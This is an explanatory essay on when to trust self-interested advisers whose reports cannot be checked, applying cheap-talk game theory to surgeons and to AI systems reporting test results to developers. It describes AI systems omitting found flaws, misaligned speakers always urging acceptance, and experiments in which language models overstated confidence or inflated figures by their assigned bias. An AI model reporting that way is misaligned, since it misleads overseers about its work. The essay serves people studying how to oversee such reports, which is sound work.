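# When to believe a self-interested expert or AI system whose findings cannot be verified

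## What an unverifiable report is, and why it may still be believed

Many decisions depend on a report from someone who knows more than the person deciding and who stands to gain or lose from the outcome. For example, a surgeon may recommend an operation he would be paid to perform, or an AI system that has spent a week testing a new training method may tell its developer that the method is sound. Game theorists, who study decisions in which each party's best choice depends on what the other does, have worked on such reports since the early 1980s, and political scientists have used their models to explain lobbying, campaigning and voting.

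The *speaker* is the person or AI system that has the information and reports it. The *principal* hears the report and decides what to do. A report is *unverifiable* when she cannot check it before deciding, or when checking would take more effort or money than it is worth. The definition includes the second case because few claims are impossible to check. In *Verification Required* (2026), two language-model agents play a communication game in which the receiving agent can verify claims at a price and the sending agent has to anticipate whether it will. Hila (2026) argues in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* that the burden of checking AI output falls on the human principal, because such output can look competent without being accurate. How heavy that burden is depends on how well she knows the subject and AI systems.

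Hila treats an AI system's conflict of interest as a disposition that comes from its training data and later tuning, not as an intention. If a system tends to give favourable reports regardless of what it finds, the principal faces the same problem whether or not the system wants anything.

### Three reports that resist checking

A patient whose doctor says she needs surgery can ask for the scans, but she cannot read them, and a second opinion takes time and money. Even if she has the operation and recovers, she will not find out whether she would have recovered without it.

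Suppose an AI system reports that a training method has no serious flaw. If it had found one, it could have shown the flaw to the developer, who could have checked it. To confirm that there is none, she would have to repeat the search, and if her staff could do that quickly, she probably wouldn't have given the job to the system. A system that searched carelessly, or that found a flaw and left it out, would write the same report as one that searched well and found nothing.

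An AI system's account of its own aims is even harder to verify. Overseers can watch what the system does, but systems with different aims may behave alike as long as the same behaviour serves all those aims. The question is also circular, because whether the principal should believe the system's answer depends on its aims, which are what she asked about.

### What constrains the speaker

In *cheap talk*, sending a message has no direct consequences for the speaker, the message binds nobody, and the principal cannot check it. The speaker may still have a reason to tell the truth, because a listener who acts on false information may do something that hurts the speaker too. Farrell and Rabin (1996) make this argument in *Cheap Talk*, and call it a verbal confusion to conclude, as some economists do, that such talk gives no incentive to tell the truth.

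In *disclosure* the speaker holds evidence, such as audited accounts or a test log, which he can withhold but cannot forge. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this approach to papers that Grossman and Milgrom published in 1981. Because the speaker can choose whether to show his evidence, his silence is informative. Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, gives an example in which the news is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the principal acts on her average estimate of it. If speakers disclose only news better than 0.5, silence means the news is between 0 and 0.5, so she estimates it at 0.25. But a speaker whose news is 0.4 would rather show it than be taken for 0.25. Once he discloses, the average among the silent drops, which gives speakers with slightly worse news the same reason to disclose, until all of them have. The argument holds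 only if the principal knows that the speaker has evidence. If he might have none, his silence need not mean that his news is bad.

Under *commitment*, a rule set in advance determines what the speaker will report in each case, and the principal knows the rule. Models built on this assumption are called Bayesian persuasion.

The same sentence can belong to any of these settings. "The method passed" is cheap talk if an AI system provides nothing else. It is disclosure if it comes with logs the system could not have altered, and it comes close to commitment if the developer chose the test beforehand and the system must report the result. Hila ranks these settings for AI output from least to most trustworthy in that order, and warns that the risks of cheap talk arise whenever people ask for neither sources nor a way to check.

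### Bayes' rule, equilibrium and babbling

Call the probability that the principal gives a claim before the report her *prior*, and the probability she gives it afterwards her *posterior*. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other, provided that she has a view of how the speaker behaves. Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients with certain symptoms need surgery, and that a surgeon recommends it to 90% of those who need it and to 30% of those who do not. Out of 100 patients he recommends surgery to 36 who need it and 18 who do not. A patient who hears the recommendation should therefore reckon:

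posterior = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 36/54 ≈ 0.67

The surgeon sends the other 46 home, of whom 4 need surgery, so a patient in that group should lower her estimate that she needs surgery to about 0.09. The average of the two posteriors, weighted by how often each message occurs, is 0.40, the same as the prior. This holds in general, as Little proves. No speaker can raise a rational listener's belief on average, because if she expected to be more confident after hearing him, she should be more confident already. So if hearing "surgery" raises her estimate, hearing "no surgery" must lower it.

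The calculation depends on the 90% and the 30%. If the surgeon had recommended surgery to everyone, the result would have been 40/100 and she would have learned nothing from his recommendation. The surgeon chooses those rates, considering how his patients will respond.

This is why the theory uses *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies, one for the speaker and one for the principal, in which neither gains by changing only their own. Cheap talk always has at least one equilibrium, called *babbling*, in which the speaker's reports are unrelated to the truth and the principal ignores them. He loses nothing by reporting this way because she isn't listening, and she is right not to listen because she can learn nothing from his reports. Farrell and Rabin consider babbling an absurd prediction when two people share a language and neither has a reason to deceive the other. They say listeners start from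 what words usually mean and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. A report is *credible* when a principal who understands the speaker's incentives still has reason to let it change her beliefs.

### A speaker who always wants "yes"

Suppose a speaker wants a yes-or-no decision to be "yes" whatever the truth, and the principal knows this and would say no without hearing from him. No message from him can change her decision. If some message, perhaps an unusually grave and detailed one, would persuade her, he would send it whether or not the facts favoured "yes", since he loses nothing by sending it. But a message he sends in every case leaves her posterior equal to her prior, so she would still say no. Little states this as a theorem, and Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a course at MIT, lists the same situation among those in which every equilibrium is uninformative.

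Here, even when "yes" is the right decision and would leave both parties better off, an expert who knows this cannot convince the other party by talk alone, however eloquent.

The result does depend on the choice being so simple. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The values to her of each good and of buying nothing are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The seller wants a sale and does not mind which good he sells, so he has no reason to lie about which is better, and telling her raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. But a principal would be unwise to count on such indifference. If the seller earns a little more on one of the goods and the buyer does not know which, his advice will follow his margin instead of the quality. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (2024) concludes that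 when speakers' preferences have nothing to do with the truth and are not exactly known, persuasion is impossible in all but exceptional cases. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) is milder, finding that some equilibria survive and others do not when the truth has only two possible values and the speaker comes to care slightly which one holds.

### What shared interests change

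Farrell and Rabin imagine a company, Rayco, with a demanding job and an undemanding one to fill, and an applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability. Rayco wants her in the demanding job only if she is able. If Sally also wants the job that suits her, Rayco can believe what she says about her ability, because a lie would get her a job she doesn't want. But if the demanding job pays so much better that she wants it whatever her ability, she would claim to be able even if she weren't, so Rayco learns nothing from her claim. Sally knows and says the same things in both cases, but the belief she wants Rayco to hold depends on her actual ability only in the first.

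The two parties have *common interests* when they would prefer the same decision given what the speaker knows. Usually this is a matter of degree. Little's speaker gives weight *b* to getting a "yes" and 1 − *b* to the principal's deciding well. When the news is bad, a successful lie gains him *b* and loses him 1 − *b*, so honest reporting can be an equilibrium as long as *b* is no greater than 1/2. A speaker can therefore have a marked preference for "yes" and still be worth believing. When the truth is itself a matter of degree, partly shared interests may allow only a coarse message, as Sobel and Crawford showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). *Information Design in Cheap Talk* (2022) describes situations in which no information passes at all, even though both parties rank the actions identically in one of the possible states of the world.

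### Persuasion and learning

A report persuades the principal if it changes her belief, but she learns something only if the new belief is more accurate than the old one.

If the patient is right that the surgeon recommends surgery to 90% of patients who need it and 30% of those who don't, her posterior of 0.67 is sound. About one recommendation in three will still be mistaken, but she has allowed for that. If he actually recommends surgery to everyone, she still arrives at 0.67 because she uses the rates she believes in, but only 40 in 100 of the patients who hear his recommendation need the operation. If she agrees to surgery whenever the probability is above one half, he has talked her into an operation she would otherwise have declined, without giving her any information about whether she needs it. Little's theorem about averages doesn't protect her, because it assumes that the listener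 understands the speaker's strategy.

In their book on how voters use other people's advice, the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins define persuasion as "one person's successful attempt to change the beliefs of another" (quoted in Wikisum, an archive of student notes), whether or not the new beliefs are accurate. Persuasion depends on the interests and knowledge that a listener perceives in the speaker. *The Democratic Dilemma*, a slide version of the book's argument (Lupia 2004), adds that those perceptions must be correct for the listener to make a competent choice. Lupia and McCubbins tested their model on people who earned a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly, after an adviser had called heads or tails. Hidden rolls of a die determined what the adviser knew and whether the adviser earned money when the prediction was right or when it was wrong. For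 some of the trials, the model predicts persuasion without a reasoned choice.

A principal can also err in the other direction, by ignoring a speaker who had the answer and was giving it to her straight.

### The running case

In practice the principal often does not know how far the speaker's interests overlap with hers. They may overlap completely or not at all. A small numerical example illustrates this uncertainty. The proposal in the example could be either the operation or the adoption of the training method that the AI system has tested.

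- The proposal is good with probability *p* = 0.3. Accepting a good proposal gains the principal as much as accepting a bad one loses her, so she accepts only if her posterior exceeds 0.5. On her prior alone she rejects.
- The speaker has private evidence that is right with probability *q*. If the proposal is good, the evidence points to "good" with probability *q*; if it is bad, the evidence points to "bad" with the same probability. At *q* = 0.5 the evidence is a coin toss, and at *q* = 1 it is proof.
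- With probability *c* the speaker is *aligned*: it shares the principal's interests and reports what its evidence shows, as "accept" or "reject". Otherwise it is *misaligned* and says "accept" whatever the evidence.

The principal knows all three numbers, but she does not know which speaker she has and cannot check the evidence. If *c* is 0, the speaker is the one who always wants "yes", and "accept" leaves her at 0.3. If *c* and *q* are both 1, she can take "accept" at face value. Anywhere between, "accept" may have come from an aligned speaker with correct evidence, an aligned speaker with misleading evidence, or a misaligned speaker who would have said it regardless. What she should do depends on how likely each of these is.

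This case is simpler than real ones. In practice, a speaker may be partly aligned, and the principal has to estimate *c* and *q* and may get them badly wrong, as the surgeon's patient did. A misaligned speaker who expects to be consulted again might also sometimes say "reject" to look honest.

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyses a similar case that runs over more than one round. An AI agent, which is honest with some probability and otherwise seeks fees, knows whether its chance of succeeding at a task is high or low and claims one or the other. The user then delegates the task or does it herself. In the two-round version, there is no equilibrium in which the fee-seeking agent reports honestly, because a user who expected honesty would blame a failure on bad luck, and the agent could exaggerate safely. The researchers then put a language model in the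 agent's role and told it its true chance of success, so that ignorance could not explain a false report. On tasks that it knew it would probably fail, the model claimed high confidence 56% of the time. They calculate that such reporting destroys 68% of the gains from delegation, and that 71% of this loss is information missing from the reports, which even a sophisticated user cannot recover.

The model was playing a role that came with a fee, so the 56% does not estimate how often AI systems in ordinary use are misaligned, which is what *c* concerns. It is some evidence of how a misaligned speaker behaves. The misaligned speaker in the running case says "accept" every time, which is worse behavior than Arghal and colleagues measured.

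## Work out how far the speaker's interests differ from the principal's

The misaligned speaker in the running case wants the principal to choose "accept" regardless of the facts. Most advisers are less extreme. A surgeon who earns more from bigger operations may recommend too much surgery without wanting to operate on a healthy patient, and an AI system whose training made it favour ambitious experiments may still advise against a hopeless one. With such a speaker, the principal should ask how far his preferred decision is from the one she would choose if she knew what he knows. She should judge a fee or preference by how much it would change his recommendation, rather than by its size.

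Crawford and Sobel built their 1982 model around that distance. Suppose a developer must decide what share of her computing budget to spend on a new training method. The AI system that tested the method knows the best share, *ω*, which as far as she knows is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If she chooses the share *a*, she loses the square of the gap between *a* and *ω*. The system would like her to spend *b* more than is best for her, so it loses the square of the gap between *a* and *ω* + *b*. (This *b* is a distance, unlike the weight that Little's speaker puts on a "yes".) Both parties know *b*. The system sends her a message, which does not itself add to the system's loss, and she then chooses *a*.

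### Why exact figures are not credible

Suppose *b* is 0.12 and the developer takes any figure at face value. A system that finds the best share to be 0.40 will report 0.52, and she will spend the share that best serves its interests. If she learns to subtract 0.12 from every report, it will report 0.64. Whatever correction she applies, the system gains by exaggerating by *b* more than she subtracts, so exact reporting is not an equilibrium for any *b* above zero.

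Vaguer reporting can be. Suppose the system reports only which of several intervals *ω* lies in. The developer then chooses the middle of that interval, which minimises her expected loss. Take a boundary *t*, with an interval of length *L* below it and one of length *M* above it. The lower message leads her to choose *t* − *L*/2 and the upper one *t* + *M*/2. A system that finds *ω* exactly at *t* must be indifferent between the two messages. If it preferred the upper one, so would a system that found *ω* slightly below *t*, and that system would misreport its interval. Since a system at *t* wants *t* + *b*, indifference means that *t* + *b* lies halfway between her two choices:

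*t* + *b* = ½ [(*t* − *L*/2) + (*t* + *M*/2)], and therefore *M* = *L* + 4*b*

Each interval has to be longer than the one below it by 4*b*. If there are *N* intervals and the lowest has length *L*, they fill the range from 0 to 1 when

*NL* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1) = 1

*L* must be positive, so *N* intervals fit only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. The maximum number of intervals is the largest whole number below ½(1 + √(1 + 2/*b*)).

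For *b* = 0.12, the left side of that condition is 0.48 with two intervals and 1.44 with three, so at most two fit. The lower interval has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26. The system can credibly say only "below 0.26" or "above 0.26", and the developer responds by spending 0.13 or 0.63. A system that finds 0.20 would like her to spend 0.32. Since 0.13 is closer to that than 0.63, it truthfully says "below". A system that finds 0.30 would like her to spend 0.42, which is closer to 0.63, so it truthfully says "above".

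When the developer knows only that *ω* lies in an interval of length *ℓ*, her expected loss is *ℓ*²/12. With no report, the interval is the whole range and her expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. With the two messages, her expected loss is the average over the two intervals, weighted by their probabilities, which is (0.26³ + 0.74³)/12, or about 0.035. The biased speaker's coarse report therefore removes more than half of her expected loss.

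*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Amiri-Margavi and colleagues, 2026) gives the same calculation for other values of *b*. The last row follows from the condition above.

| Bias *b* | Most intervals possible | Boundaries between them | Principal's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.180, 0.510 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.026 |
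| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

When *b* is 0.25 or more, the system can convey nothing, because the lower of the two intervals has shrunk to zero length at 0.25. Just below that value, it can convey very little. With *b* = 0.2, for example, the boundary is at 0.10, so nine times in ten the developer learns only that the best share is above 0.10.

The intervals are short at the bottom of the range and long at the top. A speaker who is known to want more than the principal does can therefore be fairly precise when he recommends little, but has to be vague when he recommends a lot. If he gives an exact high figure, the principal should treat it only as "high".

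The effect of the bias *b* also depends on how much the principal already knows, because *b* matters relative to the range she considers possible. If the developer has established on her own that the best share lies somewhere in a range 0.48 wide or less, a bias of 0.12 is at least a quarter of that range, and she can learn nothing more from the system. So a bias that is tolerable in a rough first estimate can make the same adviser useless for fine adjustments.

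The speaker is also worse off because of this. According to figures from Hasani Balyani and colleagues, the system's own expected loss at *b* = 0.12 is 0.050 with the two messages, but would be only 0.014 if it could commit to reporting *ω* exactly and the developer believed it. The system would be better off giving up the option of exaggerating, but it has no way to do so in cheap talk. The developer would lose only 0.014 if she let the system make the decision.

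### Several equilibria, and no guarantee of the best one

The calculation gives the largest possible number of intervals, but there is also an equilibrium for every smaller number, down to a single interval, which is babbling. At *b* = 0.04 there are four such equilibria. Sobel and Crawford showed that, under some further assumptions, both parties prefer the one with the most intervals if they compare them before the speaker learns the facts. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist and gave a correct proof of the same theorem.

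Once the speaker has seen the facts, he may no longer want the principal to act on his reports. A system with *b* = 0.12 that finds *ω* = 0.38 wants the developer to spend 0.50. She would spend exactly that if she ignored all reports, but she spends 0.63 after the truthful message "above 0.26". A small *b* therefore allows reports to be informative but does not guarantee it, because the outcome depends on what each party expects of the other. An adviser has no reason to choose his words carefully if the principal has already decided to ignore him.

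The rule that intervals grow by 4*b* assumes squared losses and equally likely states. A yes-or-no decision works differently. Suppose that in the running case accepting is worth 1 to both parties if the proposal is good and −1 if it is bad, and that the speaker gets an extra *k* from acceptance. If his evidence is proof (*q* = 1), he will report bad news honestly as long as *k* is no greater than 1, which is Little's condition in other units. If his evidence is right only 80% of the time, a proposal that it marks as bad still has a probability of 0.06/0.62, or about 0.10, of being good. Apart from *k*, he would then lose an average of 0.81 from acceptance instead of 1, so he is honest only if *k* is no greater than 0.81.

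Up to that limit, his preference for "accept" does the principal no harm. Above it, he says "accept" regardless of his evidence, as the misaligned speaker does. If she is choosing a point on a sliding scale, any bias makes his advice somewhat less precise, and the loss grows gradually. But if she is choosing between yes and no, she needs to know whether his bias exceeds the limit.

### Speakers who always want the same thing

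Measuring the conflict of interest as a distance *b* makes sense only if the speaker's preferred decision depends on the facts. A salesman on commission wants the sale whether the product is good or bad, so there is no fixed distance between his preferred decision and the buyer's. If such a speaker always wants a single quantity to seem higher, he can convey nothing about it. Wolitzky's seller with two goods was informative because he compared them and did not care which one he sold. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010) show in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* that comparisons can be informative even when the speaker cares very much which option is chosen.

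They assume that the speaker has information about at least two matters, that his satisfaction depends only on the principal's estimates of them and not on the truth, and that she knows exactly how. There is then always an equilibrium in which his messages change her estimates. Their example is a news network that knows how serious two political scandals are. Let each scandal's seriousness be equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the other's. The network gets more viewers when the estimate of either is higher.

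If the network cares equally about both scandals, it can credibly report which is worse. The audience then estimates the severity of that scandal at 2/3 and the other at 1/3, on average. The two estimates add up to 1 whichever scandal the network names, so it gains nothing by naming the wrong one.

Now suppose the network has a partisan reason to care four times as much about the first scandal. If the audience still read its message as a plain comparison, naming the first would be worth 4 × 2/3 + 1/3 = 3 to the network and naming the second only 2, so it would always name the first. But a lopsided comparison still works. Suppose the network names the second scandal whenever that one's seriousness exceeds 0.32 plus 0.36 times the seriousness of the first. When it names the second, a rational audience puts the first at about 0.44 and the second at 0.74. When it names the first, they put them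 at about 0.56 and 0.26. Four times the first estimate plus the second comes to 2.5 in both cases, so again the network has no reason to lie. The audience raises its estimate of the named scandal only slightly when the network is known to favour that story, and much more when it names the other one.

A dividing line of this kind always exists. If the line turns gradually through half a circle about the centre of the range, the two messages change places, so the one that was better for the speaker becomes the worse one. At some angle along the way, the two messages are equally good for the speaker.

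The audience cannot learn the quantity the network cares about. The weighted total is 2.5 both before and after the report, whichever message they hear. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that when the speaker's satisfaction is a weighted sum of this kind, a series of finer comparisons can reveal almost everything except the total. A principal should therefore ask a speaker with fixed wishes to rank options, but should draw no conclusion from the ranking about whether any of them is good enough.

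Better information always helps a principal who decides alone, but it can leave the members of a committee worse off. In one example, a defence lawyer concedes that his client behaved badly in one respect in order to win over some jurors on another. This lowers the probability of a conviction, and the jurors can end up worse off than if he had said nothing, because each is bound by a verdict that depends on how the others react.

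The argument also requires her to know his wishes. Chakraborty and Harbaugh find that it still holds under some departures from its assumptions. If there is a small chance that the speaker always makes the same recommendation, a speaker of the expected kind can still be informative. If his wishes depend slightly on the truth, he gains little by lying. But the 2024 paper on nearly independent preferences requires that he gain nothing by lying, and it reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion.

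An adviser who agrees with the principal about which option is best may still mislead her if she can reject them all. *Pandering to Persuade*, by Che et al., studies an adviser who ranks the alternatives exactly as the decision-maker does but disagrees with her about the value of choosing none. If he always recommended the best alternative, some recommendations would make her more willing than others to choose something. He is therefore tempted to recommend the alternatives she would accept more readily, even when another is better, and Che et al. find this distortion unavoidable unless the disagreement is trivial. A developer who asks an AI system which of two training methods is better, but may adopt neither, is in the decision-maker's position if the system's recommendations lean towards adopting something.

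### When everyone knows what the speaker wants

Lipnowski and Ravid's *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (2017) assumes only that the speaker cares about which action the principal takes, not about the truth, and that she knows his preferences among the actions. His information need not concern several quantities. In their example, a lawmaker can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or keep the status quo. Exactly one reform is good, and she considers each equally likely to be the good one. Passing the good reform is worth 1 to her, passing the bad one −3 and keeping the status quo 0, so she will pass a reform only if she is at least 75% sure it is good. Without advice, she keeps the status quo. A think tank knows which reform is good but cares only about what passes. It gets 2 from reform 2, 1 from reform 1 and 0 from the status quo.

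If she simply followed its advice, the think tank would recommend reform 2 every time. But the following pair of strategies is an equilibrium:

- When reform 2 is the good one, the think tank always recommends it. When reform 1 is good, it recommends reform 1 two times in three and reform 2 the rest of the time.
- The lawmaker passes reform 1 whenever the think tank recommends it. When it recommends reform 2, she passes that reform half the time and otherwise keeps the status quo.

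The think tank recommends reform 1 only when it knows that reform 1 is good, so she is right to follow that recommendation. When it recommends reform 2, she is exactly 75% sure that reform 2 is good, which leaves her indifferent between adopting it and not. The think tank expects a payoff of 1 from either recommendation, because she always adopts reform 1, which is worth 1 to it, and adopts reform 2, which is worth 2, half the time. It therefore has no reason to depart from its strategy. Compared with no advice, the think tank's expected payoff rises from 0 to 1 and hers from 0 to 1/3. Her gain comes entirely from the cases in which the think tank recommends reform 1, the reform it likes less.

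The lawmaker's occasional refusals keep the think tank honest enough to be useful. If she always passed reform 2 on its recommendation, the think tank would recommend nothing else. Her refusals are also the least realistic part of the example, because she has to refuse exactly half the time even though she is indifferent each time and gains nothing from keeping to that rate. Some managers do something roughly similar when they approve an adviser's pet projects less often than his other suggestions.

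Lipnowski and Ravid also prove that a speaker with known motives can benefit from talking in essentially every situation except a plain yes-or-no decision and problems with the same structure. For example, if the principal in the running case could also approve a small pilot, and would do so at a probability of 0.4, the speaker still could not persuade her. Any message that raised her estimate above 0.3 would have to be balanced by another that lowered it, and he would never send the second because it would lead to rejection. The think tank does better because bad news about one reform is good news about the other. To learn something from a speaker who always wants approval, the principal should offer him rival proposals instead of a smaller version of the same one.

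### What people do

The theory assumes that both parties reason their way to an equilibrium, and it would be of limited use if real speakers did not respond to *b* at all. *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) reports an experiment in which students at the University of California, Los Angeles played a version of the game for money. A computer drew a secret number from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and showed it to the sender, who sent the receiver a message about it. The receiver then chose a whole number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the secret number, and the sender earned most when the receiver's choice exceeded it by a known gap *d*. No two players met more than once, so nobody could build a reputation with a partner.

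The researchers tested four gaps between the speaker's interests and the principal's. Across these gaps, the most informative equilibrium ranges from complete honesty to babbling. The table compares that equilibrium with what happened in 1,110 plays of the game. It shows the correlation between the secret number and the message, which is 1 if messages always match the truth and 0 if they are unrelated to it.

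| Gap *d* | What the sender can credibly convey | Correlation, predicted | Correlation, actual | Receiver's points, predicted | Receiver's points, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | the exact number | 1.00 | 0.92 | 110.0 | 101.8 |
| 1.2 | "1 or 3" or "5, 7 or 9" | 0.75 | 0.90 | 95.4 | 93.5 |
| 2 | "1" or "more than 1" | 0.50 | 0.73 | 87.4 | 83.7 |
| 4 | nothing | 0.00 | 0.39 | 71.6 | 65.8 |

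Messages became less informative as interests moved apart, as the theory predicts. But they remained more informative than any equilibrium allows, except at the smallest gap. Varying the payoffs or giving senders only a noisy signal of the number made little difference. Cai and Wang saw no clear sign of learning over 31 rounds.

The receivers' earnings in the last row are evidence against being more trusting than the theory recommends. With a gap of 4, a receiver who ignored every message and always chose 5 would have averaged 71.6 points. The actual receivers averaged 65.8, even though the messages were informative, because they believed too much of what they heard. When the message was "5", for instance, the average secret number was 3.25, so a receiver who took the message literally chose too high. Senders earned about 7 points more than the theory predicts.

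Part of the explanation is that people reason to different depths. Some senders always told the truth, and some receivers always believed what they heard. Other senders named the number they wanted the receiver to choose, which works best against a receiver who believes them. Other receivers subtracted *d* from whatever they heard, which works best against those senders. Cai and Wang could assign about three quarters of their subjects to a type like these.

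According to *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, 25 years of later experiments support the prediction that less information passes as interests diverge, but give little or no support to the prediction that speakers report in intervals. Senders tend to inflate the true figure by an unstable amount. Whether a principal can rely on senders being more honest than theory predicts depends on why they are honest. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. strategic thinking*, found that the great majority of truthful messages in their strategic task were also the sender's best response given their beliefs. Such senders may stop telling the truth when their beliefs change. Minozzi and Woon (2016), in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, had two senders with private interests address one receiver, and found that exaggeration grew over time and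 communication broke down. This setting is harder than one with a single sender whose interests differ by a known amount, but it is closer to ordinary life.

### Language models in the speaker's place

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had four language models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B) play the speaker in Sobel and Crawford's game. Each prompt gave the true value of *ω*, the value of *b* and both parties' payoffs, and asked for one short message. The prompts used five values of *b*, from 0 to 0.12, and three wordings: a neutral one, one with an instruction to maximise the model's own payoff, and one with a statement that accurate and honest communication was important. Each model received 200 values of *ω* for each combination of *b* and wording, so the four models sent 12,000 messages in total.

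The researchers divided the range into 20 equal bins and estimated what share of a reader's uncertainty about the right bin the messages could remove, from 0 for babbling to 1 for full disclosure. At *b* = 0.01 the models scored 0.94, compared with 0.53 for the most informative equilibrium. At *b* = 0.12 they scored 0.78, compared with 0.18. The models' messages carried between 1.8 and 4.2 times as much information as the theoretical maximum, though they carried less as *b* rose. The wording of the prompt made almost no difference.

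Nearly all of the models' messages contained a number close to *ω* + *b*, rather than an interval. At *b* = 0.08, for example, the best-fitting line starts at 0.077 and has a slope of 0.97. Because the exaggeration is regular, a reader who knows about it can subtract it and recover the truth almost exactly.

A speaker who reports *ω* + *b* to someone who takes him at his word gets exactly the decision he wants, so Hasani Balyani and colleagues are generous in concluding that, in this narrow setting, the models are not exploiting the incentive to mislead. The models behaved like some of Cai and Wang's senders, who named the number they wanted the receiver to choose. The offset appears in results that pool all three wordings, so the request for honesty seems to have done little to remove it. The models did not take the second step in the reasoning, which is to allow for a reader who sees through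 the exaggeration, and that step is what leads to vagueness.

At *b* = 0.12, even a credulous reader would have done quite well. An error of 0.12 on every decision gives an expected loss of 0.014, against 0.035 in the best equilibrium. Taking an exaggerated number literally does limited damage when the exaggeration is small and steady. The damage was far greater in the test by Arghal and colleagues, because a model that claims a "high" chance of success in both cases gives the reader no number to adjust downward. A principal therefore has reason to ask for a figure on a scale, even from a speaker she expects to inflate it.

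Some features of the measurement weaken the result. The reader in the benchmark was a statistical procedure trained on pairs of messages and true values. A principal who receives unverifiable reports has no such pairs, so she can make the correction only if she knows *b* from some other source. The researchers had also planned to judge over-disclosure mainly by counting the distinct steps in the reader's responses, and by that count the models did not exceed the equilibrium at any *b*. The count was clearly a poor measure, since it came to two even at *b* = 0, where the models simply stated the truth, but the main finding rests on a measure the plan had listed as secondary. When asked what each party ideally wanted, Llama answered correctly in only 1 of 15 attempts, compared with 15 for Claude, 13 for GPT-4o and 10 for Gemini, though leaving Llama out hardly changes the results.

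### Stated payoffs and trained interests

The benchmark's most serious limitation is that a sentence in the prompt assigned the models their *b*, and the receiver's choice had no consequences for them. Their figures rose with *b*, which shows that they took the sentence into account, but not that they wanted what it described, let alone how they would speak on behalf of something their training had actually rewarded.

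An interest acquired in training could produce different behaviour, because the training would also have shaped how the system pursues it. If a system is rewarded based on how its readers respond, and the readers learn to discount its figures, it may learn to exaggerate more or to become vague. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which agents learned the game by trial and error, and their messages also tended to become less informative as *b* rose. Those agents had no natural language and no prior training in being helpful. Neither study shows what a language model would do after many rounds of such rewards. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, a paper on language models that announce their intentions in repeated games, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) say that researchers are still studying whether such models share the human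 habits of over-communicating and misjudging biased messages.

The four models are also no longer the newest, and they had to answer at once, in no more than 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and without explanation. A newer model that can reason before answering might also reason about how the reader will interpret an inflated figure. It might then give vaguer answers, as the theory predicts, or report the truth. These results are weak evidence of what such a model would do.

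The benchmark's design may be its most useful part for an overseer who wants to estimate *b* in a real system. The researchers gave the models the same 200 values of *ω* at every level of bias, so any change in the reports had to come from the change in interest. An overseer can make the same comparison with any interest she can switch on and off, for instance by telling a system in half of the trials that a favourable finding will lead to its wider use. But the comparison will not reveal an inclination that training has given every copy of the system, because that inclination will be present in all of the trials.

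## Decide whether to act when interests and knowledge are both in doubt

The developer in Sobel and Crawford's model knows how far the system's preferred share is from her own, and that the system has found the best share. Principals often know neither. A patient seeing a surgeon for the first time may not know whether the surgeon earns more by operating or has treated enough similar cases to judge. Lupia and McCubbins's *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998) is about listeners in this position, mainly voters, jurors and legislators who have to make choices based on what strangers tell them.

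### Two doubts about the speaker

In their model, the principal accepts or rejects a proposal. She assigns probability *p* that accepting is better for her, *c* that the speaker shares her interests, and *k* that he knows which choice is better. (In the earlier yes-or-no example, *k* was the extra payoff from acceptance.) The speaker says that accepting is "better" or "worse", and he may lie. He gains when she chooses well if he shares her interests, and when she chooses badly if their interests conflict.

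Lupia shows that, apart from babbling, there is only one equilibrium in which the two words keep their ordinary meanings. In that equilibrium, a knowledgeable speaker who shares the principal's interests tells the truth, and one with conflicting interests says the opposite of what he knows. A speaker who does not know the answer relies on the prior and says what he expects will lead to the outcome he prefers. The principal follows the advice.

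This equilibrium can exist only if *c* is above 1/2 and *k* is above zero, so the principal must believe that the speaker probably shares her interests and may know the answer. At *c* = 1/2, a knowledgeable speaker is as likely to lie as to tell the truth, so his "better" carries no information even if he holds proof. At *k* = 0, he has nothing to tell her, however closely their interests align. Only something outside the conversation, such as a threat of checking, a penalty for lying or a visible sacrifice made in order to speak, can take the place of common interests.

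The two conditions are minimum requirements. If *p* is 0.3 and the stakes are equal, as in the running case, the principal needs *c* above 0.7 even when the speaker is certain to know the answer.

### Perceptions persuade, facts decide the result

The probabilities *c* and *k* describe what the principal thinks of the speaker. His actual interests and knowledge can affect her belief only through them. So, as Joseph (1999) explains in *Hearing Voices*, a review of the book, neither knowing the answer nor sharing her interests is necessary or sufficient for a speaker to persuade her. An honest expert will fail to persuade her if she takes him for a fraud, and a fraud will succeed if she believes he is honest and knowledgeable.

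Lupia and McCubbins distinguish three outcomes for a listener: she is enlightened, is deceived, or learns nothing. Lupia calls a voter competent if she makes the choice she would have made with more information. By that standard, a persuaded listener is competent only if the speaker actually knew the answer and shared her interests, or if she was lucky.

She can be deceived even if her reasoning is sound. If she correctly puts *c* at 0.8, one speaker in five is still against her, and she cannot tell which. Following the advice may be her best policy and still mislead her in a particular case.

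### Solving the running case

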